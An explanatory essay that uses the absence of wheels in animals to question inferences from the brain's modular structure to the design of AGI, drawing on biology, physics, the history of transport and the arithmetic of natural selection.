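# Wheels, evolution and the brain: when evolved solutions are a poor guide to engineered ones

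## What does the comparison with wheels object to?

For most of the history of AI research, the human brain was the only example of general intelligence available to study. People who want to know what artificial general intelligence (AGI) will look like therefore tend to pick out a feature of the brain and conclude that AGI will have it too. The comparison with wheels is an objection to this inference. Engineers put wheels on nearly everything they build to carry loads over land, yet no animal rolls on wheels. Someone who had studied only animals would have predicted that a good land vehicle walks. Predictions about AGI based on the brain could go wrong in the same way.

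Two papers from February 2026 contain predictions of this kind. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe that the brain "is not a monolith, but a system of systems". They take this to suggest that no single system will adapt the way humans do, and they recommend a hierarchy of diverse models. Salatiello (2026) argues similarly, at greater length, in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. The brain consists of modules, subsystems with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them, and people learn from few examples and generalise well. Salatiello proposes that AI designers find out which modules the brain uses and build counterparts, such as a separate module for memory or for reasoning.

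Both papers also give reasons that don't depend on the brain, and the comparison with wheels doesn't count against these reasons. Goldfeder and colleagues point out, for instance, that a network learning several tasks at once can do worse when the tasks compete for its capacity.

AGI here means an AI system that can do well across roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks people can do. The reference article *General intelligence* illustrates that range with a bee, which builds hives by instinct, and a beaver, which builds dams by instinct. A human can look at both and think up a huge dam with honeycomb reinforcement. People disagree about whether human intelligence is really general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just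 plain incorrect", The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Defining AGI by the human range avoids this dispute, because people meet that definition automatically.

Organisms differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and the variants that help their bearers reproduce become more common. This process, natural selection, needs no designer. In an example from the essay *An Alien God*, genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, while genes that help rabbits escape foxes spread among rabbits. An evolved solution is a structure that natural selection has produced, such as the brain. An engineered solution is a structure that people, or tools they direct, produce for a purpose they have chosen.

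A trained neural network counts as engineered. It uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In the training method, called gradient descent, a program compares the output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats with more data. Engineers choose the network's layout, its data and the measure of error, but nobody sets the weights by hand.

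### An argument from the brain's specialised parts

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (DragonGod, 2022) spelled out the inference from brain to AI more fully than either of the 2026 papers. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, labelled the essay "exploratory and unconfident".

The essay describes two hypotheses about general intelligence. It might be compact, with one general procedure that copes with all the domains that matter in the real world. Or it might be an ensemble, which achieves generality by combining many specialised procedures or by generating new ones as new problems arrive. A compact procedure has to be efficient to count, because random search will eventually solve any problem with a finite list of candidate answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. DragonGod treats the two hypotheses as ends of a spectrum and expects the truth to be near one end.

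DragonGod sees the human brain as an ensemble of inherited regions specialised for vision, movement, hearing and language. Within vision, separate circuits handle faces, objects and places. An adult who suffers damage to the face region can lose the ability to tell faces apart but still recognise objects, a condition called prosopagnosia. In a very rare opposite condition, people can't recognise objects but can still recognise faces. So the circuits that recognise objects in general cannot take over face recognition.

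DragonGod also cites perceptual narrowing in infants. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they do better with human faces. In studies of Caucasian infants, three-month-olds recognised familiar faces from four racial groups, six-month-olds recognised only Caucasian and Chinese faces, and nine-month-olds recognised only Caucasian faces. DragonGod argues that a recogniser that was fully general, even if only for faces, would not narrow like this.

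The brain damage is better evidence than the narrowing, because even a fully general learning procedure, if trained mostly on one kind of face, would become good at that kind and poor at the rest. Narrowing shows that the skill people end up with is narrow, but not whether the procedure that acquired it is. DragonGod concedes a related point, that in people blind from birth the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which may be a sign of a universal ability to learn.

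Adults continue to develop specialised brain machinery, and long practice at chess, the piano or typing may build circuits dedicated to the task. DragonGod guesses that some higher-level, general machinery handles planning, abstraction and the rewiring itself, but thinks it works by producing narrow procedures for each task.

The step from the brain to AI is a matter of probability. Ensemble intelligences could exist in a world where compact ones are possible. But compact ones would be more efficient in such a world, so DragonGod would expect the typical general intelligence there to be compact, and the one known example is not. In symbols, DragonGod's claim is that

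P(ensemble brain | compact intelligence is feasible) < P(ensemble brain | compact intelligence is not feasible).

If that inequality holds, the human brain is evidence for the ensemble view, and the ratio of the two probabilities determines how strong that evidence is.

DragonGod finds further support in the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so one method can beat another only by exploiting structure in the problems it actually meets. The real world plainly has structure, but DragonGod suspects it doesn't have enough for one compact method to succeed everywhere, because human intelligence looks like an ensemble. This reasoning relies on the brain again, so the theorem adds less independent support than it seems to.

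According to DragonGod, whether intelligence is compact or an ensemble mainly affects how fast AI improves. If it is compact, an improvement to the general procedure raises performance in every domain at once, gains can compound, and a fast takeoff (a rapid climb far past human ability) becomes possible. If it is an ensemble, better prediction in one domain doesn't carry over to others. DragonGod adds that the returns to better prediction within a domain shrink exponentially. For example, if each improvement is worth half as much as the one before (1, then 1/2, then 1/4), the total never exceeds 2, however many improvements are made. Investors would put their money elsewhere, progress would be slow, and strongly superhuman AI might never be worth building. DragonGod derived the shrinking returns for predictors that earn money as bettors or insurers do, and warns that winner-take-all contests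 can behave quite differently.

The conclusion about speed is shakier than the one about brains. A commenter on the essay pointed out that some agents make new special-purpose processes as needed instead of carrying a fixed stock, and that such an agent could get better at making them, which would help in every new domain. DragonGod replied that the essay had meant agents that generate their procedures, and that the gain would be faster learning of new domains, without greater accuracy in all the existing ones. That may be right, but faster learning everywhere is still an improvement across domains. Another commenter asked why an AI that can run many copies in parallel shouldn't learn all the domains.

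DragonGod also saw the weak point in the inference from the brain. The essay concedes that how far anyone should update depends on how powerful an optimiser evolution is and on whether the human brain is at or near a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a very different design would be better. An ensemble brain might have evolved early, leaving evolution no route to a compact one. DragonGod allows for this but keeps the conclusion, doubting that the ensemble form was "sheer happenstance".

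### The objection

The same disagreement came up in a forum thread about whether narrow AI could grow into AGI. One participant proposed adding a module for each new problem, plus a supervisory module to arbitrate between them. Another answered that modules for driving, walking and playing the guitar don't help when somebody needs to talk to the machine. Someone then pointed out that human intelligence had evolved this way, as a fish brain with modules stuck on haphazardly. The reply was that evolution and human engineers work differently, and that evolution had needed three million years. The other side accepted this, but saw no evidence that general intelligence is more than a large collection of specialised modules.

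If evolution and engineers do work differently, as this concession allows, the history of the fish brain is no longer a reason to expect AGI to come about by adding modules. The only remaining support is that the one familiar case looks modular, and even this is open to challenge. Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS* presents the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that the neocortex, which handles deliberate control, and the cerebellum, which handles much of movement, evolved together in all mammalian lineages. On that account, the neocortex was not a late addition. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* goes further, treating the brain as a general learner, and makes very different predictions about the likely route to AGI. People on both sides of the dispute about anatomy therefore draw conclusions about machines from the brain.

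The wheel objection applies to both, because it leaves the anatomy alone and questions what comes after. Set out in full, with F standing for any feature of the brain, it runs as follows:

1. The brain is an evolved solution, and AGI would be an engineered one.
2. The brain's having F is a reason to expect F in AGI only if evolved and engineered solutions to the same problem tend to share such features.
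3. Carrying loads over land is a problem that both evolution and engineers have solved. Engineers rely on wheels, and no animal travels on them.
4. So evolved and engineered solutions to the same problem can differ in their most basic features.
5. Nobody has shown that general intelligence is a problem on which the two would agree.
6. Therefore the fact that the brain has F does not, by itself, establish that AGI will have F.

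For step 3, a biological wheel is a body part that turns freely and without limit around an axle, so an animal that curls up and rolls downhill doesn't have one. Such parts do exist. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that evolution has invented a fully rotating wheel three times. None of these wheels carries an animal over land, which is enough for the objection, though how far the case generalises depends on why animals lack wheels. One forum commenter protested that evolution has designed lots of wheels, by first evolving graduate students. This is true in a sense, but if everything people make counts as evolved, AGI will too, and there will be no separate category of engineered solutions to compare with evolved ones.

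The argument depends mostly on step 5, because steps 3 and 4 refute only the universal rule that engineers always reach the same solutions as evolution. Hardly anyone believes that rule, and DragonGod certainly doesn't. Someone who thinks engineers and evolution usually agree can accept the wheel as an exception, and will then want to know whether intelligence resembles transport in the relevant respect.

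Several writers have made the same general point without using wheels. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, argues that the brain's machinery is the product of one evolutionary history, under the constraints of biochemistry, and that much of what it does is incidental to the computations it performs. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) notes that the brain has many mechanisms for assembling itself in the womb and repairing itself throughout life, which a machine assembled by people does not need. It also quotes LeCun, nine years before the "system of systems" paper, warning against simply copying biology. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences.

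*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) grants that carelessly following nature's path may mislead, and notes that designing aeroplanes directly from aerodynamics works better than evolving them. But it points out that nature was the only known maker of human-like intelligence. This suggests a reply to the comparison with wheels, because a designer with no other example has some reason to consult the one available, even if it is a poor guide.

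### Five different inferences

The argument "the brain has it, so AGI will have it" combines claims of very different strength. We can separate five of them and ask, for each, whether similar reasoning about transport would have misled someone who had seen horses but never a cart.

| Inference from the brain | The same inference from a horse | Does the wheel count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is possible. | Carrying a load over land is possible. | No |
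| General intelligence needs no more resources than a brain uses. | Carrying the load needs no more energy than a horse uses. | No |
| AGI must have feature F. | A land vehicle must have legs. | Yes, carts refute it |
| AGI will probably have feature F. | A land vehicle will probably have legs. | Yes, it becomes less secure |
| What the brain lacks cannot work. | Wheels cannot work, since no animal rolls on them. | Yes, carts refute it |

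One working example is enough to show that something is possible, however it came about. Even after people built carts, horses were still proof that land transport is possible.

The resource claim is safe for the same reason, since the brain shows that some arrangement of matter can run on about 20 watts. By Salatiello's figures, a brain uses 3.15 megawatt-hours in eighteen years, while training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours. That is about 400 times as much, for a system well short of AGI. The comparison favors the brain, however, because it omits the hundreds of millions of years of selection that shaped a newborn's wiring before any learning began. It also doesn't guarantee that engineers will find an equally efficient arrangement, or that they could do so in silicon.

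The comparison with wheels is a much stronger objection to claims about what AGI must have. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to such a claim when they infer from the brain's many systems that no single system will adapt as humans do, although they soften it with the word "suggests". A single brain can show that a design with F works, but not that every design without F fails. To show that, someone has to find a constraint in the task or in physics that pushes every good solution toward F, whatever process produces it.

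Page rejects the brain's machinery as a model but lists six computations that any adaptive system must perform, including telling itself apart from its surroundings and adjusting to what it meets. Part of the evidence is that creatures as different as amoebae, insects and mammals all perform them. Evidence from many species is a better basis than one brain, but the objection still partly applies. Animals in every lineage also travel without wheels, and a list of requirements for land transport that included "no wheels" would have been wrong. Page also argues that a system lacking any one of the six would fail. That argument would settle the matter, but it has to hold without the comparison across species.

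DragonGod's main conclusion is about what AGI will probably be like, so a single exception such as the wheel weakens it but doesn't refute it. How much the wheel weakens the conclusion depends on how often evolved and engineered solutions match, and on how likely an ensemble brain was to evolve even if something compact would have worked better. Checking whether specialisation also appears inside AI systems is a separate and more direct test.

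After concluding that humans contain no compact general optimiser, DragonGod's essay goes further in its closing thought: "Perhaps, none exist in our reality." This treats the brain's lack of a compact optimiser as a reason to think none can exist, and the same reasoning would have ruled out carts because animals have no wheels. The "perhaps" is warranted, because DragonGod had already described how the inference could fail. If evolution had no route from an ensemble brain to a compact one, brains would be ensembles whether or not compact intelligence is possible, so their structure would be no evidence that engineers can't build it.

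## Why have animals not evolved wheels?

Animals may lack wheels because evolution had no route to them, or because an animal with wheels would have been worse off. The correct explanation affects what we can infer about brains from the wheel. Biologists have talked about the question far more than they have written about it. Michael LaBarbera, an anatomist at the University of Chicago, opened his 1983 paper "Why the Wheels Won't Go" by calling the question part of biology's "professional folklore" and saying that every biologist has favourite explanations for it. Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don’t Animals Have Wheels?* (2013) reprints the passage.

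### Rolling animals and spinning molecules

Plenty of animals roll. The small crustacean *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, from the Pacific coast of Panama, has legs too short for walking on land, so when a wave throws it up the beach, it somersaults backward to the water. Its curled body rolls along the sand for nearly half of each somersault, according to Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature*. Scholtz (2008), in *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?*, describes others, including a caterpillar that rolls backward away from attackers and a Namibian spider that pulls in its legs and rolls down slopes. None of these animals has a biological wheel, because the whole animal turns.

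Dung beetles come closer to using a wheel. A beetle cuts out a piece of dung, shapes it into a nearly perfect ball and pushes it for up to several metres, usually walking backwards. The tips of its hind legs mark out an axis parallel to the ball's axis of rotation. Scholtz considers this the nearest thing to a wheel in nature, although the ball is a tool and not part of the beetle's body. Dung rolling evolved independently several times, and several lineages later lost it.

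Living things do have true rotation at the scale of molecules. About half of all known bacteria have at least one flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped filament that turns to drive the cell through water, at up to 60 times the cell's own length per second. The filament sits on a rod that passes through the cell wall and spins freely in it. At the base of the rod is a ring of proteins, the rotor, surrounded by other protein units that are fixed to the cell wall. The cell keeps a higher concentration of protons (hydrogen ions) outside its membrane than inside, and protons flow back in through the fixed units. As they pass through a unit, it changes shape and pushes the ring round by a small step. The ring keeps turning for as long as protons flow, whereas a muscle has to lengthen again after every pull.

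Archaea, single-celled organisms separate from the bacteria, evolved a rotary filament from a different starting structure. A third rotor, the enzyme ATP synthase, occurs in all known organisms. Protons flowing through a membrane turn a ring, which turns a shaft inside a fixed head, and the head uses the motion to make ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. These three rotors match Yudkowsky's count of the times evolution has invented a rotating wheel. Every animal contains vast numbers of ATP synthase rotors, but no animal uses a rotor to move. A sperm cell's tail looks like a bacterial flagellum, but it only bends, moving its tip in a circle.

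### Could an animal grow a wheel?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1981 essay "Kingdoms Without Wheels" that wheels work well but that animals are "debarred from building them". A wheel has to turn any number of times, so no blood vessel or nerve can connect it to the body without getting twisted up. Gould asked readers to imagine having axles at the ends of their legs and wheels for feet, and to say how blood and nerve impulses would reach the wheels, in a passage reprinted by *Counterfactual Question of the Day*. The biologist Richard Dawkins raised the same difficulty in a 1996 newspaper essay. Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes his remark that the picture of knotted blood vessels is "too vivid to need spelling out".

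Bacteria avoid this difficulty because they are tiny. Small molecules can cross short gaps by diffusion, but the time they take grows with the square of the distance. It is roughly x²/2D, where x is the distance and D measures how fast the substance spreads. For oxygen in water, D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Oxygen therefore takes a quarter of a millisecond to cross one micrometre, about the width of a bacterium, but about seven hours to cross one centimetre. The cells in a large living wheel would suffocate if they relied on diffusion alone.

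The flagellum hardly needs even diffusion, because its filament is made of protein and contains no cells. It does need building material, so new protein units travel through the hollow axle rod and filament and lock into place at the far end. Dawkins considered whether ducts through the middle of an axle could similarly carry blood in animals, but doubted that any useful intermediate forms could lead to this arrangement.

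Muscles would also have trouble driving a wheel. A muscle works by pulling on the two parts it connects, so a muscle connecting the wheel to the body would stop the wheel from turning freely. The animal would need some kind of crank, like a cyclist's pedals, or would have to push itself along with its other limbs.

These objections apply to a wheel of living tissue, but a wheel could be made of dead tissue, as the physiologist Jared Diamond pointed out in "The Biology of the Wheel", published in *Nature* in April 1983. Claws, hair and scales have no blood or nerve supply either, Diamond noted, so the supply problem can't be the only reason that animals lack wheels. *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* (G:alpines, 1983), posted to an online joke forum within a week of the article's publication, reproduces much of it.

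Scholtz sketches how such a wheel might grow. A ring of horn or hair-like material could form around a part of the body and come loose from it, while glands supplied a lubricant. Earthworms do something similar when they secrete a ring of mucus that encircles the body and then loses contact with the region that made it. Scholtz's wheel would only roll passively, though a tail could push the animal along.

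An even better precedent is the crystalline style, a rod in the digestive system of certain clams and snails. The animal continuously forms the rod from secreted material in a sac lined with cilia, tiny beating hairs that turn it. As the rod turns, it winds in strands of mucus, and its far end dissolves in the stomach, releasing digestive enzymes. Biologists aren't sure whether it turns continuously or in bursts. Still, it is visible to the naked eye and seems to rotate freely, with the cilia as its motor and new secretions replacing what wears off.

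A wheel that carries an animal's weight would be harder to make than a rod that stirs food. It would wear much faster, and a detached ring, unlike a claw, has no living root from which to regrow. The animal might have to discard it and grow another, as a crab does with its shell. These problems are serious, but they don't make a wheel impossible. Science Musings (1993) draws the same conclusion from machines that pass electricity or coolant into spinning parts. It argues that whatever engineers can build must be possible in principle for nature, although it concedes that a biological version is hard to imagine.

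Even if a finished wheel is possible, evolution may be unable to reach it. Selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, or at least does little harm, and a wheel that doesn't yet turn would only get in the way. In the essay that Live Science quotes, Dawkins suggests that the wheel may lie on "the other side of a deep valley", meaning that the intermediate forms would be worse than legs. An engineer can skip those forms by designing the finished wheel on paper.

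Live Science overstates the argument when it says that a wheel must work perfectly to work at all. A slightly oval wheel still rolls, though badly. A bigger problem is that the same reasoning seems to rule out the flagellum, which exists. Many disease-causing bacteria inject chemicals into other cells with a kind of protein syringe, which shares a set of proteins with the base of the flagellum. Whichever of the two came first, some parts of the flagellum's motor can be useful when nothing rotates. Parts of an animal wheel might likewise have started out doing something else. Nobody has identified a plausible series of steps by which a large animal could evolve wheels, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

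### Would a wheel be worth having?

LaBarbera asked why animals should not evolve wheels, rather than why they could not. Diamond's article takes the same approach and concludes that animals lack the wheel because "they are better off without it".

On a hard, flat surface that conclusion looks wrong. A wheel rolls where a sledge would slide, and it turns at a steady speed, while a leg has to speed up and slow down at every stride. G:alpines copied some of Diamond's figures for the energy needed to move one gram of weight one kilometre. A person walking uses 0.75 calories and the same person on a bicycle uses 0.15, a fifth as much. A Cadillac uses 0.8, slightly more than the walker. A person in a wheelchair uses 0.57, only about a quarter less than the walker, so wheels alone don't guarantee as large a saving as the bicycle's.

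Wheels lose much of their advantage on soft ground. A wheel presses a continuous rut into the surface, while a foot dents it only where it lands. By Diamond's figures, rolling resistance is five to eight times as high on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. If all of a cyclist's effort went into rolling resistance, a fivefold increase would raise energy use from 0.15 to 0.75, the same as for walking. The actual loss is smaller because some of the effort goes into pushing air aside, and walking on sand is tiring too. Wide, large wheels sink less, and Diamond recommended them for a hypothetical rat with roller skates on its paws. An elephant on roller skates would do worse because of its weight.

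Steps and stones are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that someone pulls a rigid wheel of radius r horizontally at the axle, with a force F, against a step of height h. The wheel and its load together weigh W. To climb, the wheel has to pivot about the edge of the step. The pull acts at a height r − h above the edge, so its turning effect is F(r − h). The weight acts at a horizontal distance of √(2rh − h²) from the edge, by Pythagoras, and turns the wheel the other way. The wheel starts to rise when the two effects balance:

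F = W√(2rh − h²)/(r − h).

| Height of the step | Horizontal pull needed to start climbing |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the radius | 0.48W |
| 0.29 of the radius | W |
| Half the radius | 1.73W |
| 0.8 of the radius | 4.9W |
| The full radius | No horizontal pull is enough |

The total energy needed is only the weight times the height, Wh, the same as for lifting the load straight up. But the puller needs the greatest force at the start. A run-up helps, and so does pulling upwards at an angle.

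A wheel that turns under its own power, with nothing else pushing it, has the same problem, because F/W in the formula is then the coefficient of friction it needs to grip the edge. Rubber on dry concrete has a coefficient of about 1, so the wheel would slip on any step higher than about 0.29 of its radius. In practice, wheeled vehicles may fail at obstacles taller than about 40% of the wheel's diameter, or 0.8 of its radius, where the formula gives a pull of nearly five times the load.

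The pull needed, as a fraction of W, depends only on the ratio of step height to wheel radius, so the same obstacle is harder for a small animal's wheels to climb. A cart wheel with a radius of 60 centimetres needs a pull of about 0.13W to get over a twig 5 millimetres high, while a rat's wheel with a radius of 1 centimetre would need 1.73W. A coarse grain of sand could stop an ant on wheels with a radius of 1 millimetre. Small obstacles are also far more common than large ones in natural terrain, according to work by the vehicle engineer Mieczysław Bekker. Diamond thought that wheeled ants would therefore fail in most habitats.

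Legs are also better than wheels for going round obstacles that an animal can't go over. LaBarbera compared people walking with people using wheelchairs, and the walkers needed less space to turn. Diamond expected that in most places with vegetation the rat would keep its skates folded away most of the time. Legs have other uses too, such as climbing, digging, grasping and fighting. An animal that replaced its legs with wheels would lose these, while one that kept both would have to grow and carry wheels it seldom used.

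People dealt with these difficulties by building roads, and Dawkins asked why animals don't. Building a road is no harder than building a beaver's dam, and some digger wasps already tamp down soil with a stone. But any animal can walk on a road that another has built. Animals that used roads without building any would have more energy left for reproduction, so selection would work against the builders. An animal might keep a road to itself inside a territory it defends, but that road would be too short to help much with long-distance travel.

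Dawkins also noticed that until recently every wheeled vehicle was pulled by an animal. The horse's legs gripped the ground and dealt with the bumps, and the cart let the horse move more than it could carry. So wheels were at first a way to haul heavy loads, which few animals need to do. Dung beetles, which do haul loads that are heavy for their size, roll them.

The problems with terrain don't apply in open water or in the air, where an animal could in principle use a propeller, so the comparison there is only about efficiency. A ship's propeller reportedly turns about 60% of the power it receives into thrust, and a typical aeroplane propeller up to 90%. A flexible fin that beats from side to side can reach 96 to 98%, and Diamond reported that large fish achieve this. Diamond wrote that the real puzzle was why engineers had failed to develop such fins.

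The result reverses for bacteria. At their size water behaves like thick syrup, and a rotating corkscrew is more efficient there than a beating tail. Bacteria swim by rotating corkscrew-shaped filaments and fish by beating their tails, which is what we would expect if efficiency determined how each swims.

### People who gave up the cart

People across the Middle East stopped using carts they already had, and the biological obstacles of twisted blood vessels and useless half-wheels can't explain why. Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels* reports the historian Richard Bulliet's finding that wheeled transport vanished there between about 200 and 500 AD and mostly did not return until after 1800. In the 1780s, the French traveller Volney remarked that there wasn't a single cart or wagon in all of Syria.

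Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, rejects the usual explanation that camels replaced carts in the Middle East because the Roman roads decayed. Gould gave this explanation, saying that camels needed less labour and water than ox carts once the roads had gone. Bulliet argues that people build roads for wheels, so the roads declined along with the carts and did not cause their decline. The dry Middle East was better ground for carts than muddy Europe, and Turkish peoples on the Central Asian steppe and American pioneers both used wagons without paved roads.

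Bulliet thinks pack camels replaced carts because they were cheaper. A camel was as slow as an ox cart, carrying 300 to 500 pounds about 20 miles a day, but it ate desert plants that were otherwise useless, and its saddle took little wood in a region short of timber. Nomads bred the camels and rented them out, so farmers and merchants didn't have to keep any. The Roman emperor Diocletian's edict on prices put camel transport about 20% below wagon transport, though these official prices may not match what people paid. Camels had lived in the region long before they replaced carts, but in Bulliet's account they could compete only after camel-breeding nomads gained enough military power to control the desert trade routes.

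Harness also mattered. Middle Eastern harness couldn't hitch a camel to a wagon effectively, so people had to choose between an ox with a cart and a camel without one. In Central Asia, where wagon harness was much better, carts survived outside the desert. The wheel's value therefore depended on local details that had little to do with the wheel itself. George Basalla, a historian of technology quoted in No Tech Magazine, compared the camel with the ox and wondered why the region had adopted the wheel at all. He attributed the neglect of pack animals to a Western bias in favor of the wheel.

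Ancient Mexico is a second case. Its peoples made small clay animals with wheels, probably as toys, but no carts. Scholtz connects this with their lack of large domestic animals, arguing that people in the Middle East got the idea of the wheel from watching the dung beetles around their herds. Mexico has dung beetles too, but without herds, on this theory, people only occasionally observed them. The theory is speculative, and a simpler explanation is that a cart is of little use without a large animal to pull it. Either way, the toys show that people can know how a wheel works without building carts.

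### Two versions of the objection

If evolution had no route to wheels, they are an example of evolution missing a good design. Arguments from the brain then face the objection that a design may be absent from the brain only because evolution couldn't reach it. DragonGod conceded that this might be why the brain isn't compact. The objection is strongest against the claim that designs the brain lacks cannot work. The molecular biologist Robin Holliday drew a similar contrast between evolution and design. He argued that an intelligent creator would have used wheels wherever they were useful, so their absence is evidence against such a creator.

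If wheels would rarely have helped animals, their absence is not a failure of evolution. Animals move their own bodies over rough ground, where legs work well, while engineers use wheels to move loads along roads. Step 3 of the argument then goes too far in treating carrying loads over land as one problem that evolution and engineers have both solved. The objection still holds in a different form, which is that the brain may be well suited to conditions that the designers of an AI system don't face. For example, a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy its owner can get from food.

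Under this version, evolved designs can also be good guides where the conditions match. When the forestry company Timberjack wanted machines for ground too rough for wheels, it built six-legged tree harvesters and tested them from 1999 to 2011. They reached places wheeled machines could not, though most forestry machines still run on wheels or tracks.

The evidence for the second explanation is strongest in water, where both large and small swimmers use the more efficient method for their size. It is also good on most land, because steps and soft ground would hinder any wheel, however it evolved. But LaBarbera went too far in writing that "organisms have evolved to use" rotation wherever it is a feasible way to travel (quoted in Science Musings). Scholtz points out that some habitats are hard and fairly smooth. Animals and plants do roll in such places, so rolling must sometimes be useful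 there, but none of them has a wheel on an axle. Perhaps these places are too small and scattered for wheels to give a net advantage, or perhaps evolution couldn't produce them.

This makes the first explanation hard to test. Where wheels wouldn't help an animal, selection wouldn't favour them, so their absence isn't evidence about whether evolution could have produced them. A few beaches and desert flats are the only places where the absence of wheels might show that evolution missed a good design. An example in which animals clearly stood to gain would be better evidence that evolution does this.

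## How do evolution, engineering and AI training find designs?

Natural selection, the people who build AI systems and gradient descent all search for designs by generating them, testing them and keeping some. How often each misses good designs depends on how it searches. AI developers leave much of the building to gradient descent, and nobody designs a trained network the way a wheelwright designs a cart. The comparison with wheels, however, contrasts evolution with engineering and doesn't treat gradient descent separately.

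| | Natural selection | Engineering | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and reshuffling of genes | Ideas, borrowed parts, trial and error | A calculation of which way to change each weight |
| Size of step | Usually small | Any size, up to a completely new design | Small, but in all the weights at once |
| Foresight | None | Some | None |
| Must every intermediate work? | Nearly always, because its bearers have to reproduce | No, although products on sale must | No, but each step aims to reduce the error |
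| Can one line copy another's solution? | Rarely, except among bacteria | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| What the process favours | Leaving more descendants than rivals do | A purpose that people choose | A low score on a measure of error that people choose |
| How the product comes into being | It grows from one cell and keeps itself alive | People and machines assemble it | Training adjusts a network that engineers have laid out |

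### The arithmetic of selection

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky calculates how slow selection is. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 3% more children on average, so that its advantage, s, is 0.03. Each generation, the ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by a factor of 1 + s. In a population of N, this ratio has to climb from about 1/N, when there is a single bearer, to about N, when only one non-bearer is left. That is a factor of N², so the number of generations needed is about

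2 ln(N)/s.

A mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That is about a month for bacteria that divide every hour, and about 19,000 years for people. Population size makes little difference, since spreading through 500,000 individuals takes only 875 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a million people.

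Most helpful mutations never spread. A new mutation has only one bearer. If that bearer can expect 1.03 surviving offspring, and family sizes vary at random around that average, it will have none more than a third of the time. The chance that the mutation eventually reaches everyone, which biologists call fixation, is about twice its 3% advantage (2s), or 6%. The same mutation can occur again, but in a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, it does so only about once in a hundred generations. It therefore takes about 1,700 generations on average for a copy that succeeds to appear, and another 920 or so for it to spread.

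Parts that depend on each other are even harder for evolution to produce. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage to animals that also have gene A, and none to the rest. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10%. So A has to spread on its own merits before B has much of a chance. An improved version of A that relies on B can then follow. Yudkowsky estimates that building a complex adaptation this way takes several million years.

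This arithmetic is the context for Yudkowsky's remark that rotating wheels have evolved only three times. The remark follows a comment by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. The count of three is weak evidence that evolution searches poorly, because wheels would seldom have helped animals anyway. The formulas are better evidence, though they give averages for one mutation at a time, and selection can act on many independent genes at once. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a crude search may be worth running if each trial takes little enough effort. Evolution's trials take no effort, and they have gone on for billions of years.

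### Crossing a fitness valley

Biologists call an obstacle like Dawkins's "deep valley" between legs and wheels a fitness valley, and populations do cross some of them.

*How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (2019) describes the simplest kind of valley. Two letters in an RNA molecule may have to match for it to hold its shape, so changing one does harm until a change to the other restores the match. Chance has more influence in small populations, so a slightly harmful first mutation may spread to every member. The second mutation is then an improvement, which lets the population cross the valley.

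In a large population this hardly ever happens, but the population can cross the valley another way. While a few individuals carry the harmful mutation, one of them may acquire the second mutation, and its descendants then take over without the population as a whole ever passing through the valley. The idea goes back to the geneticist Gillespie, and Iwasa and coauthors named it stochastic tunnelling, according to *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition in a stochastic population* (2018). *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) reports that double mutations of this kind occur in cancers and microbes and have driven waves of pandemics.

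*Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* gives the rate of tunnelling as the product of three factors: the number of harmful single mutants alive, the chance that one of them gets the second mutation, and the chance that the double mutant then spreads. For example, a population might have a billion bacteria, Yudkowsky's mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, a first mutation that lowers fitness by 1%, and a pair that together raises it by 3%. Selection removes single mutants as fast as new ones arise when there are 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 of them. A successful double mutant then appears at a rate of 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.06 per generation, or once in about 1.7 million generations. At one division an hour, that is 190 years. A population of a million would need 1.7 billion generations.

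The width of the valley matters even more. With two harmful intermediates in a row, each reducing fitness by 1%, the wait is a million times longer, and even the billion bacteria would need about 190 million years.

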